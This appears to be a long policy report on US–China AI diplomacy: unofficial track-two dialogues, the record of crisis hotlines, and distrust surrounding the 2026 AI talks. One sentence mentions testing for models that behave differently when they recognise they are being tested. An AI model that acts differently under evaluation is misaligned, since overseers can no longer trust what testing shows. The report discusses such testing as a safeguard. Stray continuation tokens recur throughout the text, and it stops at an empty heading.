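Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, joined another series in about 2020. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes the series' May 2024 meeting, held around the time of the official Geneva talks. The series was probably the dialogue run by INHR, a non-governmental organisation, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* mentions a working group in Thailand that month and lists participants from 13 countries, including retired generals, diplomats and people from companies.

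This group spent nearly two years agreeing on 22 practices for testing military AI, which appear in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). One is that governments should consider standards for investigating serious incidents. An American participant told DefenseScoop that this is needed because neither country would let the other investigate an accident on its territory, so each would need some other reason to believe the cause had been found and fixed.

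The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation, also spent two years on a draft code of conduct for AI-enabled military systems. The participants were academics and former officials from the United States, China, Europe and Latin America. More recently, the Centre has worked with Tsinghua on dialogues between Chinese and European experts. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes four, held in 2024 and 2025.

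The meetings most relevant to an acceleration warning took place in Geneva in July and October 2023, and the Financial Times revealed them in January 2024. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened them. Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The large Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part, according to DailyAI. One participant said more meetings would follow, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024), but it is unclear whether they did.

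The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, a non-profit that has organised exchanges since 1972, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its members talk off the record, then agree on recommendations for both governments. The eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, discussed AI, semiconductors and ways for the governments to communicate more, according to the committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

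The clearest example of track 1.5 is a general dialogue with AI on its agenda. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, holds it with the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party, which manages the party's foreign contacts. About 40 people attended the third meeting, in Beijing on 25 August 2026, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). The newspaper says officials from both countries took part, but the participants it describes in more detail are Chinese officials and American business and policy figures. A message given there might reach the Chinese government directly without any American official backing it.

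Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also began talks on AI with Chinese counterparts. Kissinger met Xi in Beijing in July 2023 and died that November. Much less has been made public about the AI talks than about the Brookings dialogue, so it is hard to tell who attends them or what they have achieved.

| Dialogue | Known meetings | Output | Still meeting? |
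|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | 14 rounds, October 2019 to June 2026 | Parallel glossaries, research papers | Yes |
| INHR–CNAS | Thailand, May 2024, and others | 22 testing practices, advice on AI and biology | Unclear |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Two-year process with Americans; four China–Europe rounds, 2024–2025 | Draft code of conduct for military AI | Unclear |
| AI companies and Chinese experts, Geneva | July and October 2023 | No public text | Unclear |
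| National Committee–Green Fund | Eighth round, October 2025 | Joint recommendations | Probably |
| Asia Society–Communist Party (track 1.5) | June 2024 and August 2026, in a series founded in 2023 | No joint text reported | Yes |

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University took part in several AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and called them very substantive, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

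### How an idea gets from a meeting to a leader

American participants reach officials mostly by talking to former colleagues. Those who went to Thailand met Pentagon officials before they left and had another meeting arranged for their return. One of them, a former senior official, said he would see old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". He hoped the Chinese participants did something similar.

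Former officials who take part in the dialogues can reach decision-makers most easily when their old colleagues are still in office. Many of the best-known American participants served under Democratic presidents, and KPBS reports that some participants find the Trump administration less engaged than its predecessors. A former official may return to government and bring an idea along, but that can take years and may depend on an election.

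Chinese participants often have a more formal connection to their government. Lu Chuanying, a regular in the Brookings dialogue, worked until recently at an institute belonging to Shanghai's city government, and other Chinese institutes belong to the foreign ministry or the Ministry of State Security. Such institutes write internal reports for the bodies that oversee them, though outsiders can seldom tell whether a senior official has read a particular report. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, say that unofficial dialogues provide information for policymaking when official diplomacy is going badly.

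Information may reach decision-makers faster through espionage. The American who described the debriefings assumed that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on his side. He didn't mind, because he wanted to impart information and thought it would travel faster if that person sent a report through Chinese intelligence. But an intelligence officer is likely to ask why the Americans wanted China to hear something, and that suspicion could make a warning harder to believe.

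Joint documents depend less on any one contact. An official who never met Shanahan can still use the 22 testing practices. But these documents take a long time to write, and the first version of a warning might have to go out within days.

### Did track two lead to the Lima statement?

The best-documented success involved military communication. China cut off direct talks between the two armed forces after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that the administration used track two meetings to float ideas about how the talks could resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then negotiated over those ideas in formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks at Woodside in November 2023.

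This is good evidence because Beran was on the receiving end and describes each step. It also shows how much depended on the government, since officials chose the ideas, used track two to test them and did the bargaining themselves.

Shanahan, a participant, told KPBS that years of quiet track two dialogue made possible the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl, also a participant, was more careful at the Brookings event. He said only that the dialogue had produced agreement on human control of nuclear launches and that the presidents had since endorsed it.

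The order of events partly supports them. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Brookings wrote that the two teams shared an understanding that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese experts had therefore accepted the principle before their government did, and perhaps helped persuade it to do the same.

But the American government didn't need track two to suggest the idea, which was already its policy. Before the Woodside summit, the analyst Bonnie Glaser told Breaking Defense (2023) that the White House was interested in limiting AI's role in nuclear command. Some Chinese media expected a joint declaration at the summit, but none was made, according to the Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*. An American official publicly asked China for a similar commitment in May 2024, Asia Financial reported.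 China was therefore hearing the same request from officials and unofficial experts, and no Chinese official has said which mattered more.

Track-two dialogues probably helped with the Lima agreement by letting Chinese experts examine the principle before their leaders had to take a position on it. Shanahan's claim that the dialogues were indispensable is much stronger than the evidence supports, and he has an interest in believing it.

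The evidence that unofficial dialogues influenced the Woodside summit is even weaker. An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the presidents' agenda at Woodside without track two dialogues, because officials first needed to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. That is plausible, but ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, so officials had little need for a think tank to convince them that AI was important.

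The incident channel is a possible third case, since a scholar at Xiao's centre had proposed something similar in May. After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian consulted leading track two participants as well as Chinese negotiators, and listed the scope and deadlines for incident notices among the likely topics for November. Track two participants and officials clearly talk to each other, but both governments also had their own reasons to want a channel.

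By May 2024 the Brookings dialogue had been running for more than four years, and its members had just published suggestions for the official talks, but the two delegations still arrived in Geneva expecting different conversations. Ryan Hass, who helps run the dialogue, calls the meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). If the experts warned either government that the other had a different agenda, the warning had little effect.

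### The Pugwash precedent

Historians have had much longer to study unofficial contacts during the Cold War. Bunn (2025), a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, notes that such contacts have often been important in nuclear arms control, though officials still needed a decision from top leaders before they could negotiate. Missile defence is one of the most debated examples.

American and Soviet scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. In early 1964, at a conference in India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe. If one side built them, the other would add enough missiles to overwhelm them, and the arms race would speed up. Many Soviet scientists found this strange, because a defence doesn't attack anyone.

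The argument continued at later conferences and in a smaller group under Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Millionshchikov and his colleagues could take it to Soviet officials through the academy. Even so, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected it when President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case to him in June 1967. In 1968 the Soviet government agreed to negotiate. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972, more than eight years after the conference in India.

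The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that these contacts helped to change Soviet policy. Sceptics can point to the cost and poor performance of the Soviet missile defence system around Moscow, and to the American programme, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. The argument could also have reached Soviet leaders in other ways, since McNamara made it officially and Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged them in 1967 to accept limits. The dispute is much like the one over Lima, because in both cases scientists and officials were pushing in the same direction.

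Even on the most generous reading, Pugwash is a poor model for sending a warning. The delay from 1964 to 1972 did not weaken Ruina and Gell-Mann's argument, but a report that AI has doubled the pace of research could be badly out of date within six months. Pugwash is a better model for the years before a warning, when each side needs to learn why the other would consider an acceleration dangerous.

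### What keeps people away

The people who know most about an acceleration have the most reasons not to attend the dialogues. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that the travellers might reveal secrets or be detained by the United States. Meeting in Munich or Geneva avoids some of these problems, but a researcher whose employer or government is nervous about foreign trips may prefer not to ask for permission.

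Those who do attend must be careful what they say. China tightened its state secrets law in 2024, and its rules now also cover sensitive "work secrets" that don't qualify as state secrets. American export rules can treat telling a foreign national about controlled technology as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. A cautious company lawyer would probably tell staff to discuss only published results.

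Publicity can also harm the companies that take part. The Virginia Star described the American companies in Geneva as working "covertly" with Chinese experts, and Firstpost called the talks clandestine, although governments knew about them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. An American company that is asking Washington for chip controls or defence contracts may not want more coverage of this kind. Shanahan says he fully understands why many people are sceptical of such meetings, and that he goes to every one aware of the risks.

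Chinese participants also need political permission, or at least the sense that they have it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an event where Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed the importance of a "green light from the top in China." He was explaining why official talks matter, but such a signal would also make Chinese experts more willing to attend unofficial ones. The September agreement between Trump and Xi may therefore have made track two dialogues easier.

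Finally, participants do not speak for their governments. David Edelman, a former official on the Brookings team, sees this as an advantage because experts can explore an idea while governments keep "total deniability". It also lets participants speak frankly. DefenseScoop's anonymous source recalled a Chinese official who, perhaps joking, suggested that a 75% safety level would be enough for a weapon and that one American might die as a result. The remark shocked the Americans, but they could argue with it without causing a diplomatic incident.

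### Preparing, sending or explaining a warning

Deniability is a serious problem for warnings sent through unofficial dialogues. If an Anthropic employee told Tsinghua scholars at such a meeting that AI had tripled the pace of the company's research, the scholars might believe it and write a report. A Chinese official reading it would want to know whether Washington agreed. The American government could deny the claim, or might not have heard it yet, and the employee could lose their job for disclosing it. Edelman himself says that a track two dialogue can never claim more access than official talks. Track two could still alert a government that had heard nothing, but a rumour might do more harm than silence if it led Beijing to assume that Washington was hiding the rest.

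These dialogues are much better suited to preparation, and the Brookings teams already have most of the tools. Schneider could write a scenario in which AI doubles the speed of research in an unnamed country, and mixed teams could work out what evidence they would want and what would make them suspicious. The glossary teams could add a term for the speed-up. They discussed their first six terms in February 2024 and published the first glossaries that August, so a new term need not take years. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at the October event that technical exchanges could cover how to test for loss of control and for models that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Such exchanges would also help each side judge the other's claims about AI research. A government could even try out a draft warning in track two before it needed one, as Beran's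 colleagues did with military talks.

Like the IDAIS scientists, these experts could also help explain an official warning after it was sent. A Chinese scholar who had worked through such a scenario with Americans could advise a minister better than one who had not, and might phone an American counterpart to check a detail. They could not wait for the next round of dialogue, which might be six months away, and the American would need permission to say anything beyond the official text. Both governments would therefore have to choose and clear a few experts in advance, which would make their conversations slightly more official.

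## Have earlier US–China crisis channels worked when they were needed?

The AI incident channel will be at least the fifth line the two governments have set up for emergencies. Chinese officials have used the earlier ones for tests, holiday greetings and scheduled talks, but in most known crises they answered late or not at all.

In April 1998, the US and Chinese foreign ministers announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. A defence telephone link followed in 2008, after years of American requests, and gained video in 2015. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for cybercrime. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) dates that hotline to 2016. The Washington Times (2020) also mentions a "space hotline" to prevent satellite collisions.

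None of these channels guarantees an immediate conversation. Under the 2008 agreement, one government requests a call or videoconference on an encrypted line, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023). The two sides may talk sooner, but they don't have to.

### The record

| Date | Event | Who tried to make contact | Response |
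|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | An American bomber hits the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Bill Clinton | Jiang Zemin, China's leader, refuses his call for several days |
| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collide | President George W. Bush and the US ambassador | The foreign ministry responds after 12 or 24 hours, depending on the account |
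| March 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | US military officials | The phone rings unanswered; the two sides talk about 24 hours later |
| From September 2015 | Cyber hotline | Unknown | No well-documented use in a crisis |
| December 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The Americans, by radio | The Chinese ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
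| Autumn 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | His Chinese counterpart takes the call |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin | Neither gets through, and China cuts military talks |
| February 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin, within hours | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe refuses the call |
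| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet at Woodside | Both presidents | Military contacts resume |
| July 2024 | The US continues to sell arms to Taiwan | No call reported | China suspends nuclear arms control talks |

Basic facts about the 2001 collision are uncertain. Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Hawaii, writes that nobody used the presidential hotline and that China answered no calls for 24 hours. Freeman and McFarland say the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the ambassador, Joseph Prueher, while the American Foreign Policy Council says he waited 12 hours for a meeting. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* says Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang without success. Bush may have called by another route, or Pacific Forum may mean only that the two men never spoke.

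Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy in 2009, told Fortune that when the Americans called China about their ship, "No one answered. It just rang." The two sides spoke 24 hours later. If the Americans were using the defence link, China kept to the 2008 agreement, which allowed 48 hours. A crisis line with a two-day deadline can therefore leave urgent calls unanswered even when both sides follow the rules.

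The 2020 call is the clearest success. Chinese leaders feared that Donald Trump would start a military confrontation just before the presidential election. Participants in unofficial (track two) talks told the Pentagon about this fear, and Milley used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland give the unofficial participants part of the credit, so track two talks can sometimes carry urgent news as well as ideas for later.

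The balloon crisis interrupted an attempt to repair relations. In November 2022 Biden and Xi had agreed to resume many of the dialogues that China cut after Pelosi's visit. Three months later an American fighter shot down the balloon, and Wei refused to speak to Austin. Washington also broke off contact that week by cancelling Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. The military talks resumed only after Woodside, 15 months after China cut them.

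The restored contacts have not yet faced a comparable crisis. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, describes use of the hotline since 2023 as limited. The cargo ship incident of spring 2026 could have tested it, but neither government is known to have called the other.

China also kept some communication open after it suspended arms control talks in July 2024. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, before China's foreign ministry announced that it would not discuss another because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Two months later, China test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon said it had received advance notice. China was willing to send a short factual message to prevent a dangerous misreading even while it refused to negotiate. A warning about AI acceleration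 would be more like that notice than like arms control talks.

The cyber hotline is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel, because it also concerned software and events that might look like an attack. In 2015 the two governments promised timely responses to requests for information about malicious cyber activity, and the hotline was for requests that ran into difficulty. The word "timely" was about as vague as "promptly" in Bessent's speech about the new channel. There is too little evidence of how the hotline was used to count it as a success or a failure.

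### Why Chinese officials don't answer

One explanation is that the person who picks up the phone has no authority to talk. Freeman and McFarland write that information in the Chinese system flows down more easily than up, and that junior officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk being accused of foreign influence. Nobody wants to speak until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

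David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When a call concerned anything more sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and call back, and then "nothing would happen". So the equipment worked and people were on duty, but they lacked permission to handle sensitive calls themselves.

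Lack of permission explains a delay of 12 or 24 hours better than it explains a refusal. Five days after the balloon came down, China's defence ministry said it had declined Austin's call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" and had seriously violated international norms. By then the leadership had evidently decided to refuse. Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defense, told the US Senate that week that China opened and closed channels to show pleasure or displeasure. The suspension of July 2024 fits his account even better, because the foreign ministry cited the arms sales as the reason.

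China's treatment of contact as a reward may also explain why it often negotiates new lines soon after a crisis. Talks on the presidential link began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. The two militaries set up a working group on crisis communication in 2020, amid disputes over the pandemic and the closure of China's consulate in Houston. The other half of the cycle is the suspension of contacts, which the Carnegie Endowment says China did during the 1995–96 confrontation and after the Belgrade bombing and the EP-3 collision.

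A third view, which Freeman and McFarland attribute to Chinese leaders, is that hotlines are "seatbelts for speeders". American aircraft fly close to the Chinese coast, and Beijing wants them to stop. If a quick call can contain the consequences of a collision, the Americans have less reason to keep their distance. An American officer would reply that the flights would happen anyway, and that the hotline only makes an accident less likely to lead to war. Both arguments are reasonable, so better equipment won't resolve the disagreement.

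Chinese scholars put more weight on the balance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, whereas China is weaker than the United States and cannot build crisis mechanisms as openly or freely. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance and maintains "a high level of secrecy", which conflicts with American ideas about arms control. These arguments explain China's reluctance to disclose information better than they explain an unanswered call, because China can answer a call without revealing its military capabilities. They could also apply to AI. A country that believes it is behind may not want to show how far behind it is, and even a precise question about an American acceleration could reveal that.

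Other Chinese commentators are more positive about regular contact. Song Zhongping, a military analyst, told Global Times that unintended incidents at sea could have wider security consequences, so the two militaries need to keep refining their rules. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the military dialogue and crisis mechanisms discussed in September 2026 could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Both men focus mainly on preventing crises, and neither claims that a general would answer a call during one.

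According to The Washington Times, US military and intelligence officials were also suspicious in 2020, fearing that China could use new crisis lines for deception.

The shorter delays seem to have come from officials waiting for instructions, while the longer suspensions seem to have been meant as punishment. The success in 2020 suggests that China will take a call when its leaders are afraid and want to hear what the caller has to say.

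### What Washington and Moscow did differently

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders had to wait while their staff decoded and translated messages. RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication* traces the first US–Soviet hotline to that experience. The two governments agreed on it in June 1963. It carried text rather than speech so that leaders could read a message carefully before answering. Operators staffed it day and night and regularly exchanged test messages.

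President Lyndon Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 for a purpose close to that of an AI warning. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft to help. Johnson told Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was entering the war. Kosygin replied the same day.

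The hotline could not make a government share information it wanted to withhold. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until after Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that obliges its members to notify one another of nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries. The convention addressed governments' decisions about whether to disclose an accident, which a better hotline would not have changed.

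In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Duty officers there work around the clock, using set formats to exchange the notices that agreements require, such as warnings of missile tests. An officer doesn't need a political decision to accept a routine notice, because the governments have already agreed on what it must contain. Even when Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023, the month in which Wei refused Austin's call, it said it would continue to give notice of ballistic missile launches.

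The US–China lines had some of these features. The defence link evidently had staff, though they could do little on their own, and Pacific Forum says the two sides use it regularly for routine matters. Officers also usually meet twice a year under a 1998 maritime safety agreement, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. The lines are weakest on duties to notify. In 2014 the two militaries agreed to tell each other about "major military activities", and they later chose the defence link as one way to do so. But the agreement isn't binding, so whoever is in charge during a quarrel has more discretion over whether to give notice.

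China does accept such duties with Russia. Under an agreement they signed in 2009, each country notifies the other of ballistic missile launches. China therefore seems to object to the relationship with Washington, or to the activities a notice might excuse, rather than to notification itself.

Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, suggests a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that an AI warning had arrived while the leadership decided what to say. Nothing the governments have published about the AI incident channel mentions such a feature.

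### How far the record applies to AI

The record contains fewer than ten real crises, nearly all of them military. It also overrepresents failures, because successful calls may stay secret while failures are reported. Milley's 2020 call became public only in 2021, in a book. Trump then suggested that Milley should be tried for treason, which gives American officers their own reason to hesitate before calling Beijing.

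A delay in warning about an AI acceleration would matter much less than delay did for the captured crew of the EP-3. A Chinese official could take a week to get instructions without making the warning useless. A 15-month suspension, like that of the military talks that began in 2022, would do far more harm. The first step in passing on a warning would be especially at risk if Washington had just sold arms to Taiwan or restricted another kind of chip.

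A warning about AI would also differ in content from these earlier messages. After most of these incidents, Beijing believed it was the injured party and expected the caller to make excuses or demands, but an AI warning might contain neither. It could resemble Milley's call, in which the Americans offered information that Beijing wanted, if Chinese leaders were already worried about the technology. But they might see it as another attempt to escape blame for dangerous behaviour if they thought the Americans were exaggerating their lead.

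In all the recorded crisis calls, Americans were trying to reach Chinese officials, so these calls offer little evidence about whether China would report an AI acceleration of its own. China's 2024 notice of a missile launch is mildly encouraging, but American sensors would have detected the launch anyway, and a company's internal AI research is much easier to hide.

### The military memorandum of 2026

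According to Xinhua, the two militaries agreed at the September 2026 summit to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The agreement appears in the Chinese text after the eight numbered results, but not on the White House's list. United Daily News, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the Pentagon had not publicly confirmed the agreement by 27 September. Beijing did not say whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing hotlines or define which events should trigger a consultation.

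The military working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry said they also discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. This was only the fourth meeting since the two sides set up the group in 2020, although the Pentagon calls it annual.

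By mid-November the talks on the memorandum were moving slowly, and this time the United States seems to have been the hesitant side. Sources told the South China Morning Post that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope, and one said Beijing appeared keen to finish it, according to United Daily News. This complicates the American complaint that China is the obstacle, though Beijing's keenness also fits its habit of negotiating such mechanisms in calm periods. A Chinese analyst told the newspaper that the existing working groups are too junior, and that the maritime talks can handle a close encounter between ships but not a nuclear emergency or a crisis over Taiwan.

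The routine meetings continued. Officers discussed maritime and air safety in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. The same day, they and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way talks on cutting arsenals.

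A week later a reporter asked China's defence ministry whether it would welcome a visit by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The spokesman replied that the two militaries were in regular dialogue and that their relations were generally stable, according to China Military Online's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026) ("Transcript of the defence ministry's regular press conference, November 2026"). It is unclear whether the two sides have signed the memorandum.

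## Do the two governments trust these forums enough to use them?

Trade officials, military officers and both presidents kept meeting through the quarrels of autumn 2026, so the two governments trust their forums enough to keep talking. But there is no public sign that either has used one to share anything sensitive about AI. American experts suspect that China is using the talks to buy time to catch up, while Chinese experts suspect that the United States is using them to keep China behind.

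### What Americans suspect

McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, makes the fullest American case for distrust in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs, and at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* after the summit he called this "the Chinese trap". His main evidence is the Geneva talks, where he says the Chinese delegation complained about export controls and asked for American technology. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think concessions to Washington helped bring down the Soviet Union.

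Rush Doshi, who worked on China for Biden, raised a different suspicion at the same briefing. Xi had begun to speak of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and Doshi thought Beijing might later use the phrase to call American competitive measures violations. Six months later, China's commerce ministry said new American chip restrictions departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This fits Doshi's suspicion, although almost any government would cite a recent agreement in that position.

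On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of running "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe the accusation will be reluctant to explain in a meeting how American companies' research has sped up.

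The accusation may affect unofficial forums too. The Huxiu essay lists Zhipu and StepFun among the six companies, and staff from both have signed IDAIS statements. An employee of an American laboratory might now need a lawyer's approval to talk to them.

McGuire proposes continuing the talks, but only about safety, and tightening chip controls as far as possible. He estimated in May that China was eight months behind the United States and that tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would accept limits it now refuses if it saw the gap widening and feared American AI. After the September summit, he said its modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow, though VOA reports that he still saw dialogue as a way to build confidence.

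Faster American research would widen the gap, as tighter controls would. If American companies doubled their pace while Chinese companies kept to the old one, the lead would grow by a month every month. Measured in progress at the old pace, it would go from eight months to 18 in ten months. On McGuire's theory, a warning about this might make Beijing more willing to negotiate. But he also attributes chip smuggling and distillation to Beijing's wish to catch up, so the same warning could lead to more of both.

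### What Chinese experts suspect

Wu Xinbo, who heads an institute of international studies at Fudan University, told a Beijing security forum in September that the United States might use AI talks as a new way to delay China's progress. China "must be very careful", he said, according to United Daily News. American technology leaders had just called for slower AI development, but Wu saw no sign that the United States meant to slow down.

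The best-known of those calls gave him some reason to be suspicious. In the essay that urged a slowdown, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". A Chinese reader could easily conclude that Amodei wanted the slowdown to keep China behind.

Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, made a similar argument. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that he expected the AI talks to yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no concession on chips. He thought Washington wanted global rules that would lock other countries into a permanent disadvantage, and that containment would become more obvious after the American midterm elections. The September agreement was vague, and new chip restrictions came less than two weeks after the elections. But a scandal at the chip company Nvidia broke between the elections and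 the restrictions, and it may explain the timing just as well.

The Huxiu essay's larger concern is who decides what counts as an incident. It says American media gave several examples of events serious enough to report, including out-of-control AI, attacks on critical facilities and leaks of technology. If Washington alone wrote the list, the essay argues, it could use the line to pressure China rather than to communicate. For example, distillation could count as a leak of technology, so Washington could use a safety channel to demand explanations from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

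The essay is by a private commentator, who may be more suspicious than Chinese officials are. Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, writes that the two countries should consider notifying each other of major AI incidents and rehearsing extreme scenarios together. She worries that rival blocs could use safety standards against each other, and she thinks the talks' success depends partly on Washington giving up zero-sum thinking. Wu also wanted the two governments to discuss rules. These experts are open to the talks, but they would look closely at any request to China in an American message.

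### The autumn of 2026 as a test

Three disputes came close enough to the AI talks to disrupt them.

| Date | Dispute | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models | The first AI session takes place on 20 September |
| Early November | Jensen Huang resigns as head of Nvidia | The presidents do not discuss him in Shenzhen |
| 16 November | The US tightens its chip rules | Beijing threatens countermeasures, and the presidents meet three days later |

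Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China. He resigned after news of extramarital affairs, including one with a former executive of a Singapore-based company under scrutiny over suspected chip smuggling. US officials suspect her of spying for China, according to *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* in The Straits Times. Trump made light of the suspicion, and he and Bessent said it had not been discussed with Xi.

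The rule of 16 November threatened the talks more directly. According to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*, data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies based in China. Those already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get one, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Exporters also need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion".

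Bessent's role makes the dispute awkward for the AI Dialogue. He leads the American side of the talks, and his Treasury Department directed and wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He Lifeng therefore has to discuss shared risks with the man whose department has just restricted China's computing power. McGuire would see no contradiction, since he recommended a similar combination of talks and pressure. To Wu or Chen, it would look like proof that the talks and the containment are one policy.

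The talks survived anyway. Beijing threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that disagreements they could not settle at once "should be managed constructively". In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions.

No public report confirms that the separate AI session planned for 27 November took place. The incident channel may not exist yet. Kevin Rudd, global president of the Asia Society, told Chinese state television in early October that he understood it was already running, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio had described it as at the concept stage. If Rudd was right, the governments trust each other more than their public statements suggest.

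The two sides also kept some subjects out of the AI talks. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said in September that chip controls were not on the agenda, and neither government has said the talks covered distillation. Many American experts would approve of such limits. Singer wants Washington to reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises, and Brookings would exclude export controls and access to American models from the talks. Leaving these subjects out protects the talks from a repeat of what happened in Geneva.

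It would make an acceleration harder to discuss, though, because computing power is one of the main limits on how far AI can speed up research. A Chinese official who heard that American research had doubled in speed would naturally ask how much computing power it had taken. The American might have to refuse to answer, which could make the warning less believable.

### Xi's words and Trump's

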